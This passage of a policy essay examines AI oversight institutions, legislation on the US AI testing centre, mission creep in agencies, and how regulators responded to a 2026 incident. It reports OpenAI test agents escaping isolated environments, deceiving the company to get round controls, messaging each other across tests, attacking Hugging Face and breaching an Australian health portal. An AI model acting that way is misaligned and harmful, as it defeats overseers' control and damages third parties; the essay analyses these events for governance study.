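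By November officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which is plausible because distance from the White House had done little to help it over the previous year. Either way, outsiders would find an informal arrangement hard to check, because the organisation chart still shows the centre inside NIST.

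Executive officials made all these changes in both countries, and neither Parliament nor Congress voted on any of them.

| Change | Who made it | Legislature's part | Where the matter went |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute stops focusing on bias, February 2025 | The technology secretary | Parliament received a statement afterwards | Two programmes in the secretary's department |
| American centre gets a new mission, June 2025 | The Commerce Department | No vote | Deepfakes and social impacts are with another part of NIST |
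| NIST told to drop misinformation from its risk guide, July 2025 | The White House | No vote | No successor named |
| Centre stops publishing assessments of models, June 2026 | The administration | Members of Congress asked why | Results may still go to agencies and developers in private |
| New body to coordinate federal AI work, October 2026 | The president | No vote | The force and the centre may overlap |

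### The bills to put the centre into law

Congress could make such changes harder by establishing the centre in law. The House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill by Obernolte in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the centre measure AI risks, "including" those to national and economic security. A future director could argue that "including" leaves room for other harms.

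The bill would let the centre help define its own remit. Within 180 days, the director would have to publish a definition of the AI systems covered by most of the centre's duties, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency. The definition would have to identify systems with implications for national or economic security, and the director could update it later. The director could also evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and decide which systems are relevant.

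The bill expressly gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power, and developers would still choose whether to have their models tested, so this much freedom is less alarming than it would be in a regulator. The flexibility also avoids the problem of a threshold going out of date. But the director, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, could narrow the definition as well as widen it. The bill contains no protection against dismissal, so another director could lose the job after four days.

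The proposal would make the director harder to bypass. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would have given Fall a stronger claim to join the discussions about Anthropic's models, though a law can't easily regulate which advisers the president listens to in private.

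The bill is weaker on publication. The director "may" publish evaluations, so a halt like the one in 2026 would remain lawful. Information a company supplies would stay confidential unless the company agreed to its release, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer gave the centre test results showing that a model can help design a nerve agent, California would have to obtain the evidence some other way before relying on it under SB 53. The clause gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it prevents the bodies that can impose penalties from using what companies give the body with the best access.

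Money remains a problem. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would not have to provide it. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that capped what the committee could authorise. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire through a special procedure.

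The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a more cautious US Senate bill from Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would define the centre's mission as helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It lists 17 functions, from testing defences against cyberattacks to identifying occupations that need AI training. One is to develop tools for detecting and labelling AI-generated content, which would bring back a subject from 2023. The list omits loss of control and political narratives in foreign models, although the centre could probably fit some work on either under its general function of assessing AI systems.

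The two bills reflect a disagreement about what the centre is for. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports writing the centre into law but told the House committee that it should focus on standards, according to MeriTalk. The Senate bill is closer to his view. The House bill gives more weight to evaluating particular systems, and invites the Commerce Secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy or another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome findings that slow an industry.

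Obernolte's wider draft with Lori Trahan, which would also preempt state laws, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reports that the preemption clause had left the draft with almost no chance in this Congress.

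If this Congress does not pass the narrower bills, they too will have to start over in January. The House version would expire five years after becoming law. Unless Congress renewed it, the Commerce Secretary could then rewrite the centre's remit again.

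## Mission creep and how to recognise it

The term "mission creep" is more useful when it means only that an overseer's activity has grown beyond its original purpose without a decision by whoever has authority to extend it. People often use it for any growth like that of the American centre, which began testing Chinese models for political narratives on the White House's recommendation.

### Telling creep from other kinds of growth

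Suppose a government sets up an institute to test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Over the next three years, four things happen:

- The minister responsible tells the institute to test for help with hacking as well.
- Models that used to answer questions start ordering laboratory supplies by themselves, so the institute tests that too.
- The health ministry begins its own tests of the same models and duplicates some of the institute's work.
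- Journalists keep asking whether AI helps pupils cheat in exams, so the institute's staff start publishing studies of cheating.

Only the studies of cheating are mission creep. The minister had the authority to add hacking, even if it was a bad idea. Testing models that order supplies is adaptation, because the danger is still a biological weapon. The health ministry's tests create overlap, which may waste money but takes neither body outside its purpose. Similarly, the AI Office and California's attorney general can both pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without mission creep.

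Adaptation is the hardest of these to distinguish from creep, because the distinction depends on how broadly one describes the original purpose. If the institute's purpose was to prevent "severe misuse of AI", even hacking was within its remit from the start. Staff who want to expand the remit can always find a broad enough description, so it is safer to rely on what the founders wrote down.

Four questions help to identify mission creep and judge how serious it is:

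1. What was the original purpose, including any changes that someone with authority has made since?
2. Who decided on the extension?
3. Did money and staff follow?
4. Did the core work suffer?

An extension is mission creep if it goes beyond the purpose and nobody with the necessary authority decided on it. The answers about resources and core work show how much harm it does. The studies of cheating may do no harm if one economist writes them, but they could do a lot if they occupy the institute's only biologists. A minister's order can do the same harm if no money comes with it. In that case the people to complain to are the minister and the legislature, since the institute is only doing what it was told.

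Mission creep can be sudden and open. The FDA publicly claimed authority to regulate cigarettes, but the Supreme Court found that Congress had never given it that authority.

### Research-ethics boards

The best-documented accusations of mission creep concern America's institutional review boards (IRBs), committees at universities and hospitals that review research on people before it starts. The University of Illinois' *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul* traces the boards to the 1960s, when they began examining medical and biological research after scandals over harmful, federally funded experiments. The rules at first applied only to medical institutions with federal grants, but universities later extended them to research without federal money. *Regulating Creativity* (2007), a law review article, describes how review also spread from medicine to much of social science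 and some of the humanities.

A University of Illinois committee criticised this growth in a report of late 2005, known as the Illinois White Paper. The committee's chair, C.K. Gunsalus, was a lawyer who had been executive secretary of the university's board. IRB Advisor's *Mission Creep* (2006) describes some of the cases behind the report. One board required an anthropologist to give written consent forms to members of a tribe who could not read. Another wanted to review a study of Ronald Reagan's taped speeches in his presidential library because Reagan was still alive at the time. The University of Illinois also describes an English professor who faced an investigation for writing a memoir without a board's approval.

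The committee blamed part of the problem on vague federal rules, which defined "research", "harm" and "risk" poorly. Each board had to work out what the words meant in fields it might know little about. Boards also feared approving a study that led to a lawsuit or a government shutdown of research at their university, so reviewing too much was safer for them than reviewing too little.

Federal audits encouraged boards to concentrate on paperwork. Auditors most often cited missing procedures and badly kept minutes, which a board can correct without thinking harder about ethics. A team from the same university repeated this criticism in *Science*. According to BioEdge's *Institution Review Boards Drowning in Paperwork*, the team warned that frustration could turn some researchers into "scofflaws" who ignore the rules altogether.

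Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Gunsalus took up the subject after hearing more and more complaints from researchers that seemed to go beyond the usual grumbling about forms. Many of the committee's members knew the system from serving on the university's board. But there was little research on how boards made decisions or how well they protected people, and the White Paper called for more. The cases show that some boards reviewed work that had little to do with protecting research subjects, but not how often this happened or whether it left boards with less time for dangerous medical studies, as the committee believed.

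Some people who worked with the boards rejected the White Paper's proposal to exempt whole fields, such as journalism and oral history. Jeffrey Cohen, a consultant to review boards, told IRB Advisor that low risk alone did not justify an exemption, because boards must also check that researchers treat people with respect and don't exploit them. He doubted that researchers could judge the risks of their own work objectively. Marjorie Speers, who ran an accreditation body for research protection programmes, argued that most work in a field like history might not need review but that some of it might. They agreed that the boards needed more study.

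Wendy Baldwin, who headed research at the University of Kentucky, offered a different defence. She told Roehr, in *Institutional Review Boards in Crisis*, that the creep was "coming from external sources" and that boards were not asking to do everything. Roehr lists these sources as other staff at the boards' institutions, outside regulators, the media and the public. Roehr also uses "mission creep" to mean more duties without more money. That definition would include an unfunded order from a superior, which a board can't fairly be blamed for obeying.

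Klitzman (2011), in *The Ethics Police?*, found similar attitudes in interviews with 46 board chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions. Many thought they had little or no power over researchers because they were "merely following the regulations". Klitzman argued that boards interpret the same regulations differently, so they must have some discretion. Researchers also had no outside body to which they could appeal against a board's interpretation.

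Pressure from journalists or nervous colleagues might explain why a board expands, but it does not authorise the expansion the way a formal instruction from the university does. Universities were entitled to have their boards review research that received no federal money, so that extension was an assigned task, whatever its merits. Reviewing the memoir and Reagan's speeches looks much more like creep. Both were far from the medical experiments that led to the boards' creation, and there is no sign that anyone with authority had decided that boards should cover such work.

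In January 2017 an outside authority, the federal government, settled part of the dispute by revising its rules on research with human subjects. According to the American Historical Association, the revised rules state that journalism, oral history, biography and similar work are "deemed not to be research". The change took effect on January 21, 2019, more than thirteen years after the White Paper, according to the University of Georgia's *New definitions for human subjects research effective Jan. 21, 2019*. Gunsalus had said five years after the report that solutions remained elusive, according to *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*. Complaints continued after the change, and in *Science Is the Thing* (2025) a radiology researcher at Yale was still calling for a new balance between boards and investigators.

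### Whether agencies want to grow

Baldwin's defence assumes that the boards did not want more work. An influential economic theory predicts that government agencies do. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials try to maximise their agency's total budget, because their pay, reputation and power all rise with it. Unlike a shop, an agency doesn't sell its output one unit at a time. It offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, so it can include work that costs more than it is worth, as long as the benefits of the most valuable work make up the difference.

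In Niskanen's numerical example, the last of the *Q* units an agency produces is worth 200 − *Q* to the public, and the average cost per unit is 75 + 0.25*Q*. A competitive industry would stop at 100 units, where the value of the last unit and the average cost are both 100. A budget-maximising agency continues until the total cost equals the total value of everything it produces, at about 167 units. By then the last unit is worth about 33 and adds about 158 to costs. The public gets no net benefit from the programme, even though no single activity is inefficient.

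The legislature could prevent this if it knew what the work cost. Miller and Moe, two political scientists, explain that in Niskanen's model the agency effectively has a monopoly on that information. An AI institute may have a similar advantage, since few legislators can tell how much it should cost to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

The model supports accusations of mission creep less than it may seem to. Niskanen assumed, but did not test, that officials maximise budgets. The example also concerns an agency that produces too much of the same thing, such as too many tests for biological weapons, rather than one that takes on new subjects. An agency might take on new subjects to justify a larger budget, but it might also avoid one that brings more trouble than money.

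The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought agencies often behave in this second way. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, he treats the idea that agencies are "always grasping for new functions" as a questionable stereotype. His example is the Massachusetts motor vehicle registry, which could have argued for handling taxes, parking fines and other public business at its offices but seemed content to provide one service. In 1981 it lost about a quarter of its staff while its workload was rising, which a successful budget-maximiser would have avoided.

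Wilson developed the argument in *Bureaucracy*. A reader's review on Goodreads summarises it as the claim that agencies usually want autonomy, meaning the freedom to run their own affairs, and that even power-hungry officials try to get rid of some tasks. *Getting Down to Details*, a review in Reason, mentions Wilson's finding that the FBI joined the drug war reluctantly. Law & Liberty notes that officials in Wilson's account care about budgets but do not simply try to maximise them.

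The British AI institute's loss of its work on bias fits Wilson's view better than Niskanen's. The institute's chair endorsed the focus on security instead of publicly defending the work on bias. An institute that wants to be left alone may be glad to lose a subject that makes enemies. But the chair's endorsement is weak evidence, because the minister had already decided and the chair had little to gain by objecting.

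An agency that appears to be expanding on its own initiative may be doing what the politicians who oversee it want. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, tried to restrict television advertising to children. It also sued the largest oil and cereal companies and investigated insurers, undertakers and used-car dealers. By 1979 many people considered it a runaway agency. Congress held critical hearings, stopped the work on children's advertising and placed new limits on the FTC's powers.

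Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), argued that the FTC had been following Congress all along. Most of the rule-making that drew criticism in 1979 had begun in Congress or at its urging. As late as 1977, members of Congress were complaining that the FTC moved too slowly. The criticism came after turnover on the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the agency. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before.

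Weingast and Moran measured the change in opinion using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC still had many cases under way that the subcommittee's old members had wanted and its new ones did not.

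Weingast and Moran also examined the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending and a smaller share under older laws that protected small businesses. We would expect this pattern if the FTC was responding to the subcommittee, although changes in public opinion could have influenced both. Weingast and Moran accepted that a study of one agency could not settle the general question.

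The FTC's history makes it harder to say who decided to extend an agency's jurisdiction. A subcommittee can encourage an agency through budgets, appointments and private conversations, without passing a law or issuing an order. Its members can then blame the agency if the work becomes unpopular. Informal encouragement isn't the same as authority, because a subcommittee may not represent the legislature, but an agency that received it did not expand entirely on its own.

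Agencies also end more often than the idea of endless growth suggests. Herbert Kaufman had found that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had ended, but Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's sample left out agencies that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, which made agencies look more durable than they were. Lewis examined 426 agencies created since 1946 and reported that 62 percent had ended by the close of 1997, although his count of 251 is 59 percent. A major cause was political turnover, which let an agency's old opponents take power.

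However, Lewis notes that when an agency ends, another one usually takes over its functions. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions together, even if some of its staff and work continued. The American AI centre got a new name and mission in 2025, but it would not have met that test because it stayed inside NIST.

Lewis's figures may not apply closely to AI institutes, because the study left out advisory commissions and research institutions. It did include the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology from 1972 until Congress abolished it in 1995. Lewis also explains that agencies created by executive decision are easier to end, because ending them doesn't require a new law. An institute created this way has good reason to avoid annoying the next government, so expanding into an unpopular subject without permission would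 be risky.

### Accusations against AI overseers

There is very little evidence that AI overseers have expanded beyond their purpose. It consists mainly of a few accusations, mostly from companies and politicians with an interest in the outcome. There is no AI counterpart to Klitzman's interviews or to the data on the FTC's cases. Some of the criticism also concerns powers that legislators openly proposed to grant, as in the dispute over California's vetoed SB 1047. A legislature that grants too much power may be making a mistake, but that isn't mission creep, because the overseer hasn't expanded its own role.

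Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made one of the accusations against the American institute, which was part of his own department. When he announced its new name and mission in June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute could hardly dispute its superior in public. Its record gives the charge little support, since it had no power to regulate, and the Commerce Department itself had assigned it the work closest to speech, authenticating AI-generated content.

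The centre's later tests for Chinese political narratives go further beyond the institute's 2023 purpose than anything Lutnick complained about, but they aren't mission creep, because the centre's superiors ordered them. Even so, the centre's budget is small, and time spent on political narratives could easily take away from its core work of testing for weapons. The public can't tell whether this has happened, because the centre doesn't publish how its staff divide their time.

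In Europe, companies made similar accusations against the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign because the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not list those measures in the announcement, which makes the charge difficult to check. xAI was more specific and called the copyright provisions "over-reach". The Commission answers that signing is voluntary. It approved the text about two weeks after Kaplan's announcement.

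The Code's subjects come from the AI Act, which requires providers to have a copyright policy and calls for codes that identify systemic risks, so they do not look like mission creep. A particular measure could still demand more than the Act does. But the Act's negotiators had accused the drafters of doing too little about discrimination. Complaints of overreach and of doing too little could both be right about different parts of the Code. They show that an accusation of overreach is a poor guide to whether an overseer has expanded its remit, since people judge the same text against the remit they would have preferred.

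The dispute over models that escape during testing is legally more serious. If a court rejects the Commission's view and holds that the research exemption covers these tests, the AI Office will have exceeded its legal power. It still won't have drifted from its purpose, because loss of control over powerful models is one of the main risks it exists to oversee, and an agent that breaks out of a test is a new form of that risk.

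Some of the British institute's research on AI's social effects may be the closest thing to mission creep, though it has attracted no comparable accusation. The institute's leaders themselves seem to have chosen to study political persuasion and emotional support, although Kyle said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

The case for calling this mission creep is weak, though. Kyle ruled out a focus on free speech, and two projects don't amount to a focus. The persuasion study also has some bearing on security. The institute was well funded, and nothing in its July 2026 cyber tests of AI agents suggests that its core work suffered. A minister would have better grounds to object if the institute did the same research with a tenth of the staff while its security tests fell behind.

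## When several overseers claim one incident, or none does

An overseer that keeps strictly to its original purpose can leave a gap, meaning a risk or event that falls outside every overseer's remit. The opposite problem is overlap, where two or more remits cover the same risk or event. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved both. Several bodies had some claim to examine it afterwards, but there is no public evidence that any of them had examined the tests that led to it.

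### How a narrow mission leaves gaps

Lee argues in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* that an agency can serve the public badly by concentrating on a narrow core mission, because it may neglect other duties the legislature gave it. If a company neglects part of a market, a competitor can step in, but another agency usually can't take over neglected duties because it has only the powers in its own statute. Many scholars and regulators think agencies work best with a narrow focus, and Lee accepts that it helps staff build expertise and get things done.

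One of Lee's examples is the US Forest Service, which began in 1905 to produce a steady supply of timber. Congress later added wildlife, recreation and grazing to its duties. Protecting wildlife often conflicts with logging, and studies found that the service's employees generally favoured timber. In the 1970s biologists warned that logging threatened the spotted owl, which depends on old forests. The service was slow to collect information about the owl, and a bitter dispute between loggers and environmentalists followed.

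Lee also discusses the American mortgage crisis of 2007. Congress had given the Federal Reserve and other banking regulators authority over consumer credit, but they saw their main job as keeping banks sound, so they gave consumer protection a lower priority. In some areas they also resisted other regulators' attempts to act. An official inquiry later criticised the Federal Reserve for its "pivotal failure to stem the flow of toxic mortgages".

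In both cases the agency already had the authority it needed, so a list of every agency's legal powers would not have revealed the gap. Lee accepts that agencies must set priorities. The problem is that they tend to choose work that suits their mission over more urgent work.

### When overlap helps

In all six of Aagaard's case studies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, managed their overlap in a way that made regulation work better. This challenges the usual complaint that overlap subjects companies to duplicate or conflicting rules. Aagaard gives two reasons why overlap can be useful: some problems cut across fields of law, and agencies with overlapping remits can ease difficulties where one statute stops and another begins.

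Suppose a faulty tank at a factory leaks a toxic gas, which injures workers and then drifts over nearby houses. Worker safety law covers the injuries, and environmental law covers the gas that reaches the houses. If the agencies enforcing these laws share their inspectors' findings, either may be able to get the tank repaired before it leaks again. An AI agent that escapes from a company's internal test and attacks someone else's computers crosses a similar legal boundary.

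Six successful cases show only that overlap can work. Lee mentions the risk that each agency will leave the work to the others. Overlap is therefore more likely to help if the agencies share information and agree on who will do what.

### What happened to Hugging Face

In May 2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to stay in isolated test environments gained unauthorised internet access. In July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. They stole internal credentials and copied private code, according to Not For Private Gain. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face raised the alarm, and it disclosed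 the incident on 21 July.

### OpenAI's own committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was in the best position to intervene before the attack, because its remit includes the safety of model development. OpenAI's staff made several decisions that seem to fall within that remit. When the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. It has also acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on these tests.

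OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the attack. The job suits the SSC but puts it in an awkward position. If managers had told the committee about the earlier escapes, investigators need to examine how it responded. If they hadn't, investigators should ask why it knew so little. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, at least had no part in its earlier decisions.

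The committee can require OpenAI to test its models more safely, but it can't fine the company or order it to compensate Hugging Face. The public may never see the committee's conclusions.

### Why California's AI law mostly missed the attack

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The attack did not meet SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state.

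OpenAI lost control of its models, but there are no reports of the death or injury that would make this a critical safety incident. From what is publicly known, the attack was also far too small to count as a catastrophe under the law.

The best remaining argument for reporting is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Such deception can be reportable even if nobody is injured, unless it occurred in a test designed to provoke it. California could argue that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than their willingness to deceive the company. It would still have to prove the deception and show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise that it had nothing to report.

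These rules can treat very similar events differently. If the agents had broken into a hospital's computers instead and one patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

### The missing risk ratings

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, separately accuses OpenAI of violating this requirement at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

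In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will give each new model a tier from one to three for each of the four main risks, including loss of control. The tier determines which safeguards apply. After publishing the framework in May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and pointed to its published evaluations, which follow its older Preparedness Framework. This partly answers the question for cyberattacks, since OpenAI did publish a rating of Astra's hacking ability. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about what it had to publish.

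Even if the accusation is correct, it concerns missing assessments of models that OpenAI released, while the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. A fine would punish OpenAI for the missing assessments, not for the attack. Still, agents in OpenAI's test environments had been getting onto the internet for weeks when it released the GPT-5.6 preview, and a serious assessment of loss of control might have led someone to look into that.

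In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom called for shutdown controls and independent audits. Both could help prevent another escape, but new rules would not normally apply to an attack that had already happened.

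### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company and its nonprofit parent on 16 November. The title page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta's main argument under it is that OpenAI misled people. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it was ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. This argument avoids the question that has troubled the AI Office, whether the law covers a model still in testing. If OpenAI made false statements about its tests, it doesn't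 matter that the models were never for sale.

The state could still, in principle, use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, because a practice can be "unlawful" if it breaks another law.

A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share, such as when a factory pollutes a town's river. This claim could be harder to win because the main victim was a single company. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer or an internet connection. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. The incidents would support the claim of a continuing public danger much more strongly if most were serious than if most were trivial.

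Bonta wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any money it obtained improperly, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would pay $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. The sum could be far larger if the court counted every customer the company misled. The order probably matters more than the money, because it could make a San Francisco judge the overseer of OpenAI's testing, with the power to punish disobedience.

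An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. He has a point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. The case is only weeks old, and the court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

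Four nonprofits sued OpenAI under the same law, in the same court, four days before Bonta did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the alleged practices, which may be difficult for advocacy groups. If both cases succeed, OpenAI could face two sets of court orders about how it develops models, and the judges would have to keep the two sets consistent.

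### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC has jurisdiction over unfair and deceptive practices that affect consumers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the FTC's investigation on 30 September. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over evidence before a possible lawsuit.

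Axios first reported these demands in Curi's *Scoop* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an unnamed Axios source as saying that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The same source said the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

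The FTC's investigation is broader than Bonta's lawsuit because it includes Anthropic and other AI companies, so OpenAI can't easily complain about being singled out. But the FTC has to connect the attack to consumers. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, and Hugging Face is a business. The request for marketing materials suggests one possible connection. If OpenAI advertised its products as safe while it was losing control of its test models, the FTC could argue that the company deceived buyers.

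Lee cites an older objection that the FTC should not set cybersecurity standards, even if the law allows it to, because cybersecurity is outside its mission and it lacks the expertise. The point about expertise is reasonable. But if the FTC had accepted the rest of the argument, the federal government might have had no body that could compel OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about these incidents as a matter of consumer protection.

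### The federal testing centre

The federal government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, has the expertise that the FTC may lack, but it can't demand anything from developers. It helped issue general advice on rogue agents in October. There is no public evidence that it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, though it could have done so privately.

The White House has not tried to give the centre stronger powers. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that companies were starting to adopt a safety framework from President Trump that relies on self-regulation.

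The FTC could make sensible use of its overlap with the centre by asking for help understanding the evidence it collects. However, companies might then tell the centre less, and the House bill's limits on how regulators may use companies' information would prevent some of this cooperation.

### Where the remits overlapped and where they didn't

The table compares what each overseer could do about the attack. It includes the European Union's AI Office, whose authority over models in testing is disputed.

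| Overseer or law | Could it examine the tests? | Could it penalise OpenAI for the attack? | Could it make OpenAI test more safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Yes | No | Yes, though its express power to halt covers only releases |
| SB 53 | Only in part, through OpenAI's framework and risk summaries | Probably not | No, beyond holding OpenAI to its own framework |
| California's attorney general, under general law | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, if a court agrees | Yes, if a court agrees |
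| FTC | Yes, as far as they concern consumers | To a limited extent for a first violation | Yes, by winning a case or reaching a settlement |
| Federal testing centre | Only if OpenAI consents | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, if the AI Act covers the models | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

The two American bodies that have used compulsory powers, Bonta's office and the FTC, relied on general laws that long predate AI agents. These laws have no computation threshold, no definition of "deploy" and no list of catastrophes, so OpenAI can't avoid them by pointing out that it had not released the models or that nobody died. Boone reports that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over claims that its chatbot harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk would not cover most of those harms either.

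General law is a poor substitute for rules about testing, though. The Unfair Competition Law, for example, contains no instructions for isolating a dangerous model. Claims of deception also depend on what a company has said, so a developer that makes no promises about its tests is harder to sue than one that promises a lot and falls short. The nuisance claim doesn't have this weakness, but it is less certain to succeed.

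The more serious gap in oversight was before the attack. Courts and the FTC mostly act after something has gone wrong. The AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The federal centre could have looked at the tests only by invitation. That left the SSC, which depends on OpenAI's managers for its information. In May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents in separate tests exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. An outside inspector with the right to visit in June might have asked why the agents were doing this.

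After the attack, the overlap had some benefits. Bonta could go to court without waiting for the FTC, and the FTC could include Anthropic while he concentrated on OpenAI. But OpenAI now has to answer similar security questions from regulators in California, Washington and Brussels. There is no public evidence that they are sharing what they learn, as agencies in a well-managed overlap would. If they aren't, each may see only part of what happened.

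The publicity may also explain why so many overseers became involved. An agency can less easily leave an incident to others when journalists are asking what it plans to do. After a less publicized escape, every agency could more easily expect another to deal with it, which is the problem Lee describes.

### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

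The Australian government has authority over its own portal, but OpenAI and the people who ran the agent are abroad. The government could investigate and ask OpenAI for records. If OpenAI refused, Australia would probably need help from American authorities or have to pressure the company's Australian business. Hacking laws are also a poor fit, because they generally require a person to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to enter the portal.

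SB 53 would have helped Australia very little. The breach apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. Even when a developer must report an incident, it reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the organisation whose computers the model entered. Requiring developers to tell victims promptly would fill this gap, but only once the developer discovers the breach.

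Bonta's complaint cites attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information as further evidence that OpenAI's testing is dangerous. If he wins an order for safer testing, it could also protect Australians. But he is suing on behalf of the people of California, so the Australian government has no say in what he asks for or what settlement he accepts.

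## Who ought to set the boundary

People harmed by AI often have little influence over an overseer's jurisdiction. For example, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and Australians had no vote on what the law covered. The main candidates for setting the jurisdiction are the overseer, the organisation it oversees, the legislature or government that created it, and an independent third party. They differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, how fast they can act and whether the public can vote them out.

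### What a review is worth

Suppose a company finds that its new model can imitate anyone's voice after hearing it for two seconds, and it is unclear whether this risk falls within the overseer's jurisdiction. There is a 2 percent chance that the problem is serious and would cost the public $500 million, mostly through fraud. The expected loss is therefore $10 million. A review would cut that loss by 30 percent, saving $3 million. The review would cost the company $500,000 in staff time and delay, so it is worth the money.

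A manager who bears the cost of the review would rule the risk outside the overseer's jurisdiction even if the chance of serious harm were 50 percent, because none of the review's benefit goes to the company.

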